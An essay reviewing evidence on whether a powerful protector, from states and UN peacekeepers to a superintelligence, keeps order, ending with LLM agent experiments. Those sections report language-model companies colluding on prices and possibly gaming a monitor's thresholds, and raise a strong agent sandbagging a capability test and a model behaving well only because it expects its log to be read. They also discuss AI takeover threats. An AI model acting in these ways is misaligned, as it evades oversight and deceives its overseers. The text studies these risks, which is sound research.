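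Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the inequality will probably hold, using computer attacks as an illustration. When both sides make a small effort, the attacker has the advantage because it needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed. With a very large effort, the defender may find and close nearly all the holes, so the advantage can shift. The lag should be shorter if many companies are developing AI at once, and longer if abilities arrive in sudden jumps.

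An AI that is able to attack its rivals may still choose not to. Suppose the leading AI values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60, and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of winning. If a failed attack went unpunished and still left it with 60, it would have nothing to lose by trying, however poor its chances. The prospect of losing trade or suffering retaliation could therefore deter superintelligences from attacking one another, much as it deters states.

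Having more rivals also discourages attack. In this example, a leader with an 80% chance of disabling one rival would attack. Against four rivals, each with the same independent chance of being disabled, its chance of disabling them all is about 41%, so it would not attack. Uncertainty about who is ahead has the same effect, because an AI that may be behind has more reason to spend its time on defence.

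Even if several powers survived the first months, they might later give way to a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He pointed to the long trend from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. He expected that better surveillance and lie detection might continue this trend, although encryption could make some kinds of central control harder. A catastrophe might also persuade people to accept a singleton, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

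He added that a singleton might be permanently stable once it had formed. Several protectors can become one at any time, through merger or conquest, but the change may be irreversible. If the farmers start with Dov alone, they may never get another choice, whereas starting with several protectors lets them choose a single one later, when they know more about which of them deserves it. That is a good reason to start with several when both arrangements seem about equally likely to protect the farmers, unless the protectors are likely to wreck the valley before the farmers decide.

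## How well have human protectors kept the peace?

Nobody has yet lived under a protector as strong as Dov, but there is a long record of weaker ones. States have policed their citizens, the United Nations has sent troops to stop civil wars from restarting, and governments have promised to defend other countries. Experimenters have also set up small groups in the laboratory and let one player punish the rest. All these protectors were human, and most were far weaker than the people they protected put together.

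### Murder in Europe since the Middle Ages

If Hobbes was right, killings should become rarer as the common power grows stronger. We can check this in Western Europe, where some courts have left records since the thirteenth century. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics. Historians had derived them from trial records, coroners' inquests and lists of people banished for killing. The average was 41 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth and 3.2 in the eighteenth. National statistics give 1.4 for the twentieth century.

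The fall came at different times in different places:

| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 47 |
| 1600–1650 | 6 | 6* | 32* |
| 1700–1750 | 2 | 7 | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

(An asterisk means fewer than five estimates.)

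The early homicide figures are unreliable. Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers*, re-examined the studies behind Eisner's database and found a lot of guesswork. One well-known estimate puts the rate in fourteenth-century Oxford, a town of about 6,000 people, at 110 killings per 100,000 people a year, but its author dropped the two years with the fewest killings because he thought their records were incomplete. The Swedish town of Vadstena once reached a rate of 120, but it had only about 400 inhabitants, so this means roughly one killing every two years. Errors in population estimates are an even bigger problem. With a better estimate of Hertfordshire's population, its rate for the early seventeenth century drops from 17.4 to 3.6. Popular charts hide most of these problems. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026), for example, plots each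 of Eisner's later estimates at the midpoint of its period, so an average over several decades looks like a measurement from a single year.

Other errors make the fall look too small. In Amsterdam around 1500, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so trial records miss most of the violence. Better medicine can't explain the early part of the fall, since doctors could do little for a stab wound before the late nineteenth century. Even Schwerhoff and colleagues accept that violence seems to have declined in several places during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. That decline looks well supported, but estimates of the medieval level could be several times too high or too low.

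The decline after about 1600 is therefore probably real, but Eisner found that the strength of the state explains less of it than one might expect. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, rulers on the continent began to punish killings as crimes, where families had previously settled them by revenge or payment. But homicide also fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government. Italian cities stayed violent despite very large police forces, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants. In New England, killings dropped sharply without better courts or policing. Eisner thought the decline matched people's trust in the state and in each other better than it matched the state's power to coerce them. Religion, schooling and a weaker culture of honour may also have helped.

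A study of London comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. In September 1829 the government created the Metropolitan Police, which had about 3,000 men by the following May. They walked regular beats in uniform to prevent crime, whereas the older watchmen and constables had mostly reacted to it. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Do police reduce crime?*, compared trials for crimes committed inside the new force's area and just outside it, before and after the change. Robbery trials fell by 40–46%, and the robbers didn't seem to have moved elsewhere. Trials for homicide and burglary didn't change significantly. Daily reports from police offices, which also include unsolved crimes, showed a 39% fall in violent crime as a whole, but had no comparison area.

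When English and Welsh counties later set up their own police forces, having one made no significant difference to crime on average, but forces with close to one officer per 1,000 people reduced it by 19%. Enough police can therefore prevent some violence, but the Italian cities had more than enough and it didn't help. People may have to trust a protector before they will report a crime to it or leave revenge to a court.

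### When the protector does the killing

Homicide statistics leave out most killings by governments. Eisner's average for Germany and Switzerland in 1925–1949 is only 1.4 per 100,000, although the German state was murdering millions of people for part of that time.

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as he thought had died in battle. Spread over the world's population in those years, that is roughly 70 deaths a year per 100,000 people, well above Eisner's average for any century.

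Rummel's total is very uncertain. He gathered high and low estimates from other people's books, some of them poor, and chose figures in between. Many specialists consider his figure of about 62 million for the Soviet Union far too high. He also counted foreigners whom governments killed in occupied countries, so some of the victims were not killed by their own protectors. But even a third of his total would be about 24 deaths a year per 100,000 people, which is more than the European homicide rate in the sixteenth century.

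One figure should not be subtracted from the other, because Rummel counted the whole world and Eisner only part of Europe. Government killing is also much more concentrated. Most states in most years murder few of their people, and a handful account for most of the deaths. Rummel found that these were mainly governments whose power nobody could check. Anyone who lives under Dov is also subject to power that nobody can check.

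### Do peacekeepers keep the peace?

Unlike a state, UN peacekeepers come from outside and usually leave. At first sight they seem to achieve very little. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War. War returned in 42% of cases without peacekeepers and 39% of cases with them.

Comparing places with and without peacekeepers could hide even a large benefit if peacekeepers go where peace is most fragile, or exaggerate the benefit if they choose easy cases. Fortna therefore checked where they went. They arrived after only 11% of the wars that one side had won outright, when peace tends to last anyway, but after 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. They also tended to avoid countries with large armies. So in several ways they took the harder cases. Among wars that ended after the Cold War without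 a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 cases with them.

Fortna then used a statistical model to compare cases that were similar in how the war ended, how many people it had killed, how rich the country was and other factors. After the Cold War, the risk that peace would break down at any given time was 68% lower while peacekeepers were present. If we also credit them with peace that lasted after they left, the reduction is 84%. The first estimate comes from only 51 cases, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 4% to 89%.

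Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied whether peacekeepers also save lives during a war. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), they compared the number of UN personnel with the number of civilians deliberately killed each month in African conflicts between 1991 and 2008. They found fewer killings when more troops and police were deployed. As the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do U.N. Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities?* notes, larger numbers of unarmed observers were associated with more killings.

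*UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, a later study by Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, covers battle deaths in Africa from 1992 to 2011. It reports that a government and a rebel group kill almost 22 of each other's fighters in an average month without UN troops, and about six with 10,000 troops. An average pair fights for about 72 months, so the difference of 16 deaths a month would add up to more than 1,100 lives per pair. However, few missions have had 10,000 troops, so the estimate for that level depends on a small number of cases.

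Observers seem to be useless in these studies, but in Fortna's they were among the most successful peacekeepers. Where they were deployed after the Cold War, the risk of renewed war was about 81% lower. These results are compatible. After a ceasefire, each side may want peace and mainly fear that the other is cheating, and an unarmed observer can reassure both. But an observer can't stop someone who wants to kill civilians, so a protector needs to be able to use force when people attack out of spite rather than fear.

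Some of the worst failures happen when people rely on a protector who won't fight. In April 1994, 90 Belgian peacekeepers camped at a school in Rwanda and raised the UN flag over it, and Tutsi took refuge there from the militias. Three days later the soldiers left. According to *The Evolution of Local-Level UN Peacekeeping*, they had no authority to protect civilians by force. The militias then killed most of the roughly 2,000 people at the school.

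Controlling for known differences between wars, as Fortna did, can't account for unknown ones. At least one side usually has to invite the peacekeepers in, and The World (2020) raises the possibility that governments do so when they already expect the violence to fall. Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, addressed this problem by using the rotation of African countries on the UN Security Council. A country with more power there gets more peacekeepers sent to the wars it cares about. The rotation doesn't depend on how any particular war is going, so it works a little like a lottery for peacekeepers. Wars that received more of them for this reason saw fewer civilian deaths. This is probably the best evidence that peacekeepers cause the improvement, provided that a seat on the Council doesn't also reduce those deaths in some other way, such as through diplomatic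 pressure.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, concluded from many studies that peacekeeping works, despite well-known problems with the data. Campbell and Cunningham (2025), in *UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?*, raise doubts about why it works, because soldiers usually arrive with mediators, election monitors and aid workers, and most studies count only the soldiers. The great powers also have to agree before a mission can begin, and their agreement may help to end a war.

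Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson (2019) compared places within African countries and found that peacekeepers reduced killings of civilians by rebels but struggled to prevent killings by government forces. One likely reason, which Villa (2021) points out in *Externalities of Consent*, is that a government can force a mission to leave by withdrawing its consent, which gives it leverage that rebels don't have. If Dov needed Ben's permission to stay in the valley, he would probably be much stricter with Ada and Cai than with Ben.

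The supply of peacekeepers isn't reliable either. According to Campbell and Cunningham, the UN has authorised no new peacekeeping operation since 2014, although wars have become more common. The number of soldiers and police on its missions fell from about 100,000 in 2016 to 52,000 in 2025.

### What is a guarantee worth?

The political scientist Barbara Walter asked why so few civil wars end in a negotiated peace. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), she found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Enemies within one country usually have to disarm after a settlement, which creates the commitment problem that Fearon described. In Walter's data, negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the treaty and usually failed when none did.

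"Always" is a strong claim to base on a small number of wars, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee treaties that look likely to hold. Later cases fit the pattern less well. Fortna's list includes Angola, where fighting resumed 16 months after the 1991 ceasefire although UN observers were there, and Cambodia, where it resumed in 1997, almost four years after the peacekeepers had left. Both cases are compatible with Walter's explanation, since observers can't enforce much and the peacekeepers in Cambodia were gone. But on that explanation, a guarantee helps only if the guarantor is willing to fight and to stay, which the two sides can't know when they sign.

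Military alliances give a rough idea of how often states keep promises to protect one another. Because alliances defend against outside attack, they are better evidence about whether strong states keep their word than about policing. An early study counted only about 27% of alliances as reliable in war. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) then read what each treaty required and found that many allies who had stayed out of a war had never promised to join that kind of war. With these cases corrected, allies kept their promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

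Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a much lower figure, about 50% overall. States honoured 66% of their commitments before 1945 but only 22% afterwards. They kept 41% of their promises to defend an ally, compared with 78% of their promises to stay neutral.

These figures probably make alliances look less reliable than they are, because an alliance is tested only when it has failed to deter an attack. Suppose that 90 of 100 alliances are reliable and attackers can usually tell which. They attack all ten countries with unreliable allies and, by mistake, five of the others. Allies then keep their promises in only five of 15 wars, although 90% of them would have done so. An alliance that deters every attack doesn't appear in the data at all. NATO, for example, may have prevented a war in Europe for decades, but counting wars can't prove it.

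The Budapest Memorandum shows how important the exact wording can be. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in which they promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders,
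- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter,
- refrain from economic coercion,
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons were used,
- not use nuclear weapons against it, except if it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power,
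- consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum didn't oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" in English because they thought "guarantees" would imply a duty to send troops. Most of the memorandum's promises are about restraint, and the most they require in response to a conventional attack is consultation.

Russia broke the first two promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, but Russia declined to take part. Britain and the United States have sent weapons and money, though the memorandum didn't require them to. Going to the Security Council would have been little use because Russia has a veto there.

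Russia therefore broke its word by attacking Ukraine, but Ukraine's other two protectors had never promised to stop such an attack. Ukraine had nothing left to withhold after it handed over its last warheads in 1996. It probably could not have used them anyway, since it would first have had to get around Moscow's controls. But if Ada gives up her weapons in return for a promise, she should check whether Dov has promised to leave her alone or to stop Ben from attacking her.

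### One punisher in the laboratory

Experimenters can test things that historians can't, such as what happens when the same group of people gets a more powerful ruler. Most of them use a public goods game. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and can put any number into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 40 coins. But a player gets back only half a coin for each coin he puts in. If one player keeps all of his coins while the others give all of theirs, he ends up with 50 and they each end up with 30. In most such games without punishment, people start by giving about half and give less and less as the game goes on.

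A single punisher can stop players from keeping their coins instead of contributing them. Ben gains 10 by keeping his coins, so he would be worse off doing so if he were sure to be fined more than 10. Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt (2009) found that people contributed as much when one player could punish as when everyone could. The group also earned more, because it wasted less on punishment.

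How the punisher is chosen also matters. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) ran a similar game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives. Giving one monitor the power to punish raised contributions, and raised them more when the farmers had elected the monitor than when the experimenters had picked one at random. This fits Eisner's suspicion that some of the effect people credit to an authority's strength comes from trust in it.

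All of this assumes that the punisher is honest. Michael Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017). Players could offer the leader a bribe, and the leader could take it or punish them. Making bribery possible reduced contributions to the common pot by 25%. In ordinary games of this kind, people contribute more when the leader can punish more severely, but when bribes were possible, they contributed less under these stronger leaders.

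A bribe can leave both the leader and the player who pays it better off. Suppose that the pot grows by a fifth, so that each coin in it returns 0.3 coins to every player, including the leader. If Ben keeps his 20 coins out of the pot, he gains 14 and the leader loses 6. Any bribe between 6 and 14 coins then benefits them both, while the other two players lose 12 between them. If the pot doubles instead, Ben's gain and the leader's loss are both 10, so no bribe can benefit both. Olson's encompassing interest works in the same way, since a leader with a large enough stake in the common pot has no reason to sell exemptions. A leader with more power to punish can also demand a larger bribe for not using it.

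The researchers tried making the leader's conduct visible and having the leader invest in the common pot. Both remedies helped in some conditions, but they reduced contributions further when the leader was weak and the pot grew slowly, perhaps because people who can see that others pay bribes conclude that everybody does. The stakes in such games are small and the players can leave with their winnings, so the 25% is not a forecast for real governments. The reversal is more important, because it shows that whether more power makes a protector better depends on whether the protector can be bribed.

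### What carries over to a stronger protector

Human protectors died, needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, and faced rivals. None of this has to be true of a superintelligence, and each difference would affect its reliability as a protector differently.

Bad government has often ended with the ruler's death. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet leadership announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. But good government can end the same way, and fights over the succession have started many civil wars. Suppose each ruler of the valley has an 80% chance of being good and rules for 25 years. Over 1,000 years, the farmers can expect about eight bad rulers out of 40, and 200 bad years. A single immortal ruler would also give them 200 bad years on average, but with an 80% chance of none and a 20% chance of 1,000.

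If the farmers can recover from a bad ruler, mortal ones are better, because nobody is stuck with a tyrant for ever. If one bad ruler is enough to destroy the valley, mortal rulers are much worse, since the chance that all 40 are good is only about one in 7,500. Removing death therefore makes protection more reliable against extinction and less reliable against permanent oppression. (It helps only if the ruler's character lasts as long as its body.)

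Rulers' need for taxes and soldiers has restrained them in a way that would be hard to replace. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas machines built to obey would have stormed it. A protector that doesn't need people's work also has less reason to keep them alive, as Thompson's model showed.

Dependence on people has also caused many failures of protection. When Hultman and colleagues wrote about South Sudan in 2014, the UN had authorised 12,500 troops but had only about 7,800 there, because it relies on other countries to supply them. A protector with machines could fill every post, and it would be hard to bribe with grain if it could grow as much as it wanted. Removing the dependence on people would probably make protection from neighbours much more reliable, but protection from the protector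 much less reliable. The second effect seems larger, because the worst killings in Rummel's count needed the cooperation of many thousands of people, and a protector with machines could carry out such killings without anyone's cooperation.

Rivals can obstruct a protector by vetoing a peacekeeping mission, arming the other side in a civil war or attacking a country that others have promised to respect. A single protector without rivals could have stopped the invasion of Ukraine if it had wanted to. But rivals have also ended some of the worst crimes that governments have committed. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979, after the regime had caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth or more of the population. Neither the Allies nor Vietnam acted mainly to rescue the victims, but their invasions stopped the killing. A protector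 without rivals would prevent many ordinary wars, but if it committed such crimes itself, no outside power could stop it. Bostrom gave this warning about singletons, which are world orders with a single decision-maker at the top.

Some writers on AI risk think this record gives too favorable a picture of the strong. They argue that a party with a large advantage has seldom protected the weak and has usually remade the world to suit itself. A few hundred Spaniards under Pizarro seized the Inca emperor and took over his empire with the help of a civil war, an epidemic and local allies. British settlers in Australia took land from Aboriginal people and treated their laws as if they didn't exist. European states divided most of Africa among themselves with little regard for the people who lived there. On their view, people could expect the same treatment from a superintelligence that had a similar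 advantage over them.

These examples are a selection of the worst, and some strong states have left weak neighbours such as Luxembourg and Liechtenstein alone. But those neighbours live among many powers that trade with each other and would object to a conquest, and the subjects of a singleton would have no such powers to protect them. A better objection to these examples is that the conquerors came from outside and owed nothing to the people they conquered, whereas people might build a superintelligence to protect themselves and test it first.

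That reply has some merit, but agents created for one purpose haven't always kept to it. The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade. By the 1760s it had an army and collected Bengal's taxes. It suppressed some wars and robberies among its subjects because disorder reduced its revenue. But it also kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1770, in which millions of people may have died.

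## What do experiments with AI agents show about enforced order?

Researchers can have language models play farmers, traders or companies, and run the same small society dozens of times, with and without an enforcer. Nobody can do this with real history, for example by rerunning Bengal's without the East India Company.

### Nine agents and a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested Hobbes's argument with nine agents played by GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbery victim could concede or resist, and a weighted coin toss decided the fight if it resisted. An agent that conceded permanently became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take anything from the subordinate, and was supposed to protect it from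 all the other agents.

All four baseline runs ended with everyone under a single sovereign, in one case on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies made up 39% of all actions before there was a sovereign and 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%, but no agent ever donated anything. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to come under a single sovereign, probably because they kept forgetting their defeats.

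This outcome seems to fit Hobbes's theory, but the researchers had written much of it into the rules. Concessions were permanent, and when a superior conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise, and eight concessions were enough to leave only one. The prompts described the agents as self-centred, free of ethical restraints, and so attached to their reputations that they would rather die than suffer slander. They also explained that an agent should concede after losing many fights to the same robber. Hunger can't have been much of a motive, since an agent's original land yielded five times as much food as it needed on an average day.

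The peace that followed was partly built into the experiment too. Subordinates had to let their superior rob them, so the fall in resisted robberies from 31% of actions to 1% is unsurprising. The published rates also pool the robberies of all the agents, so they don't show how much the sovereign took. The remaining robberies made up 4% of actions, and one agent in nine performs about 11% of actions, so if the sovereign committed all of them, it would have robbed a subject about every third day.

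GPT-3.5 had almost certainly seen *Leviathan* and summaries of it in training, and may have simply continued a familiar story. Changing the agents' levels of aggressiveness and greed made hardly any difference, which would be expected if the model was following a plot it knew, but also if the rules of the game allowed few other outcomes. Researchers could test these explanations by describing the same choices in unfamiliar words, letting subordinates withdraw, and adding some societies in which nobody can concede. Dai and colleagues claim only that their prompts and constraints can produce this pattern, and warn against reading it as evidence about human societies.

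The sovereign wasn't a strong agent, either. With the strengths the researchers chose, the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest less than two-thirds of the time. Like Hobbes's sovereign and unlike Dov, it ruled because the others had given up resisting.

### Putting the rules outside the agents

A better test of enforcement compares the same agents with and without it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give three reasons to expect a difference. Training may leave an agent with goals its developers didn't intend. An agent may treat a written rule as optional when the rule gets in its way. Agents that behave well alone may learn to collude when they interact. So they propose relying less on what agents learn in training and putting rules, monitoring and penalties in a separate system around them.

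The core of this system is a "governance graph", a public list of the states an agent can be in, such as "active", "warned", "fined" and "suspended", and of the evidence needed to move an agent from one to another. It also includes ways back to good standing. An enforcer may make only the moves on the list, and records each one in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on price collusion. Suppose Ada and Ben both sell apples and pears. If Ada gradually leaves the pears to Ben and he leaves the apples to her, each can sell less at a higher price without the two ever discussing it. In the experiment, two language models ran companies that sold two products, and over many rounds each model chose how much of each product to make. The researchers scored every run from 0 (no sign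 of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the companies had divided the market than competing companies would.

The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the companies tried to make money. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a simple program monitored the market and punished signs of collusion with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market.

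| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement lowered the score for all three models and for all three pairings of different models. If enforcement had no effect, the chance of all six scores moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

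The companies didn't stop colluding at the mere threat of a fine. The enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. The size of the fines may explain why. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially the same condition for deterrence as the one for Ben's thefts, with the extra profit from collusion in place of the stolen grain. Suppose a company earns 100 a round by competing and 150 by colluding, and the enforcer catches half of all collusion. With a fine of 35%, colluding still brings in

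0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 97.5 ≈ 124

on average, so it pays. With a fine of 75%, it brings in about 94, and the company does better to compete. On these numbers, a company that looks only at its profits would carry on until it reached the second level of fines.

The experiment leaves some doubt about what reduced collusion. Companies under the enforcer also received a new notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. These reminders might have helped even without fines, and a fourth condition with notices alone would have shown how much. The enforcer also looked for roughly the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to score the runs, so a company could lower its score by avoiding those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds like these. Total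 profits fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion did decrease, although the fines themselves may account for some of the fall.

Suspending one company in a two-company market gives the other a monopoly. The enforcer used suspension only 12 times. A protector who locks up Ben for robbing Ada has a similar problem if Ben was the only one who could stop Cai.

### When the agents have to punish each other

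The companies in the market spent nothing to run its enforcer, but a collective of AIs like the one Hendrycks proposes would need members willing to put their own resources into enforcement.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this with a public goods game like those used in laboratory experiments with people. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds, and any tokens they put into the common pot grew by 60%. Before each round, every agent chose between a group in which members could punish or reward each other and a group in which they couldn't. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one.

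If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18, so free-riding no longer pays. But each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the others, and if even one does, the free-rider loses only 15 and still comes out slightly ahead.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishment per unit of reward |
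|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

Llama and GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions, but Llama rarely punished anyone and GPT-4o never did. They had little need to, because none of their copies were free riders. Their cooperation seems to have come from training, so it is weak evidence of whether they could keep order among agents that weren't already inclined to cooperate.

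The models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cooperation. That conclusion is fair, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, and also punished more. Its average payoff still fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, below the 40 each agent gets if nobody contributes or punishes. The agents probably lost more tokens to punishment than they gained from the extra cooperation. All these models are old now, and newer ones may play quite differently.

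Agents can also form an order that no one designed. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) reports that in a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, agents meant to work separately developed shared conventions and coordinators, and some came to treat the group's wishes as reasons to act.

### Bad bargains that break no rule

A nightwatchman who stops all force and fraud will still let Ada make a bad deal. If Ben's AI agent is much better at haggling than hers, he can buy her grain cheaply every autumn, and the nightwatchman will enforce the contract.

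Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want people to be free to have AI agents act for them online, but they acknowledge early evidence that the side with the weaker agent loses. One study they cite, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. It compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Weak sellers got 7% to 14% less for the same goods, and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. Buyers had less to lose, since even the strong models settled on average only 6% below the retail price.

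The sellers lose a larger share of their profit than of the price, because they also have costs. If goods cost Ada 70 and she would normally sell them for 90, a price 14% lower cuts her profit from 20 to about 7. Weak agents also broke their own users' instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main comparison, went over its buyer's budget at a rate of about 12%, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

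Newer models show a similar gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents traded in four parallel markets, and in two of them a coin toss decided whether a person got Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees then exchanged goods according to the results of a market in which everyone had Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

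The employees didn't notice. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A protector who waits for complaints could miss this kind of loss, because Cai may never find out that a better agent would have sold his grain for more, even though he would notice an empty barn.

A more capable model isn't always a better negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its results, although larger models did better within the Gemini family. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents can work out what the other side wants but often fail to use it, so the opening offers largely determine the final deal. Consistent with this, in the Anthropic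 experiment Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. If opening offers explain much of the gap, teaching weaker agents to ask for more may be an easy way to close some of it.

Pattison and colleagues mention two remedies proposed by others, and don't expect either to be easy. One is a baseline service that would give everyone a reasonably good agent. This would help the people who are worst off now, but the gap would open again whenever the rich could buy something better. The other is to give agents credentials that show how capable they are, so that each deals only with agents of similar ability. This could protect Ada from Ben's agent, but it would also stop her from selling to him, even if he is the only one who wants her grain. A strong agent would also have a reason to do badly on the capability test so that it could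 bargain with weaker agents.

### An experiment with a selfish protector

The enforcer in the market experiment was a fixed program. It had no use for the companies' money, and the companies could not bribe or attack it. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether a reliable outside system can make agents of roughly equal strength follow a rule. They provide little evidence about whether a protector with its own interests would want to enforce the rule, or whether it would itself leave the protected parties alone.

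*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes putting matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing what happens. Researchers could use the same method to compare different protectors.

Eight copies of a small model could play the farmers, and a much more capable model could play Dov. He can see into every barn, block thefts, impose fines and take grain. One farmer is too old to grow anything. The prompts should avoid Hobbes's vocabulary and shouldn't say how a ruler normally behaves. The researchers would then vary three things:

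- **Dov's instructions.** In half the runs they tell him only to collect as much grain as he can, and in the other half to protect the farmers.
- **The farmers' power.** In half the runs any five farmers can remove him, and in the other half nobody can.
- **Dov's need for the farmers.** In half the runs he receives machines halfway through, without warning, that can farm the whole valley.

This gives eight combinations. At 40 runs each, the experiment would take 320 runs, plus some with no protector and some with a fixed program in Dov's place. The researchers should count thefts between farmers separately from what Dov takes, since he could nearly end theft among the farmers and still leave them poorer.

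If Dov wants only grain, is patient and cannot be removed, Thompson's model predicts that he will tax the farmers at first and take everything once the machines arrive. The old farmer, like the widow in the earlier example, pays no tax, so a selfish Dov would probably ignore thefts from him from the start. A Dov instructed to protect the farmers should neither take everything nor ignore the thefts. If he does either, his instructions have failed when the farmers most needed them.

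The researchers could then repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models as Dov while keeping the farmers the same. The trend would be more informative than any single result, because people worry about a protector with a larger lead over them than Dov would have over the farmers in any run. If Dov takes more as his lead grows, even when instructed to protect the farmers, that would be a serious warning about such a protector.

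Good behaviour would be harder to interpret. Forty runs without a betrayal would show only that the betrayal rate is probably below about 7%. A capable model might also realise that the valley is a simulation and treat the farmers well because it expects someone to read the log.

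## Could protection work across interstellar distances?

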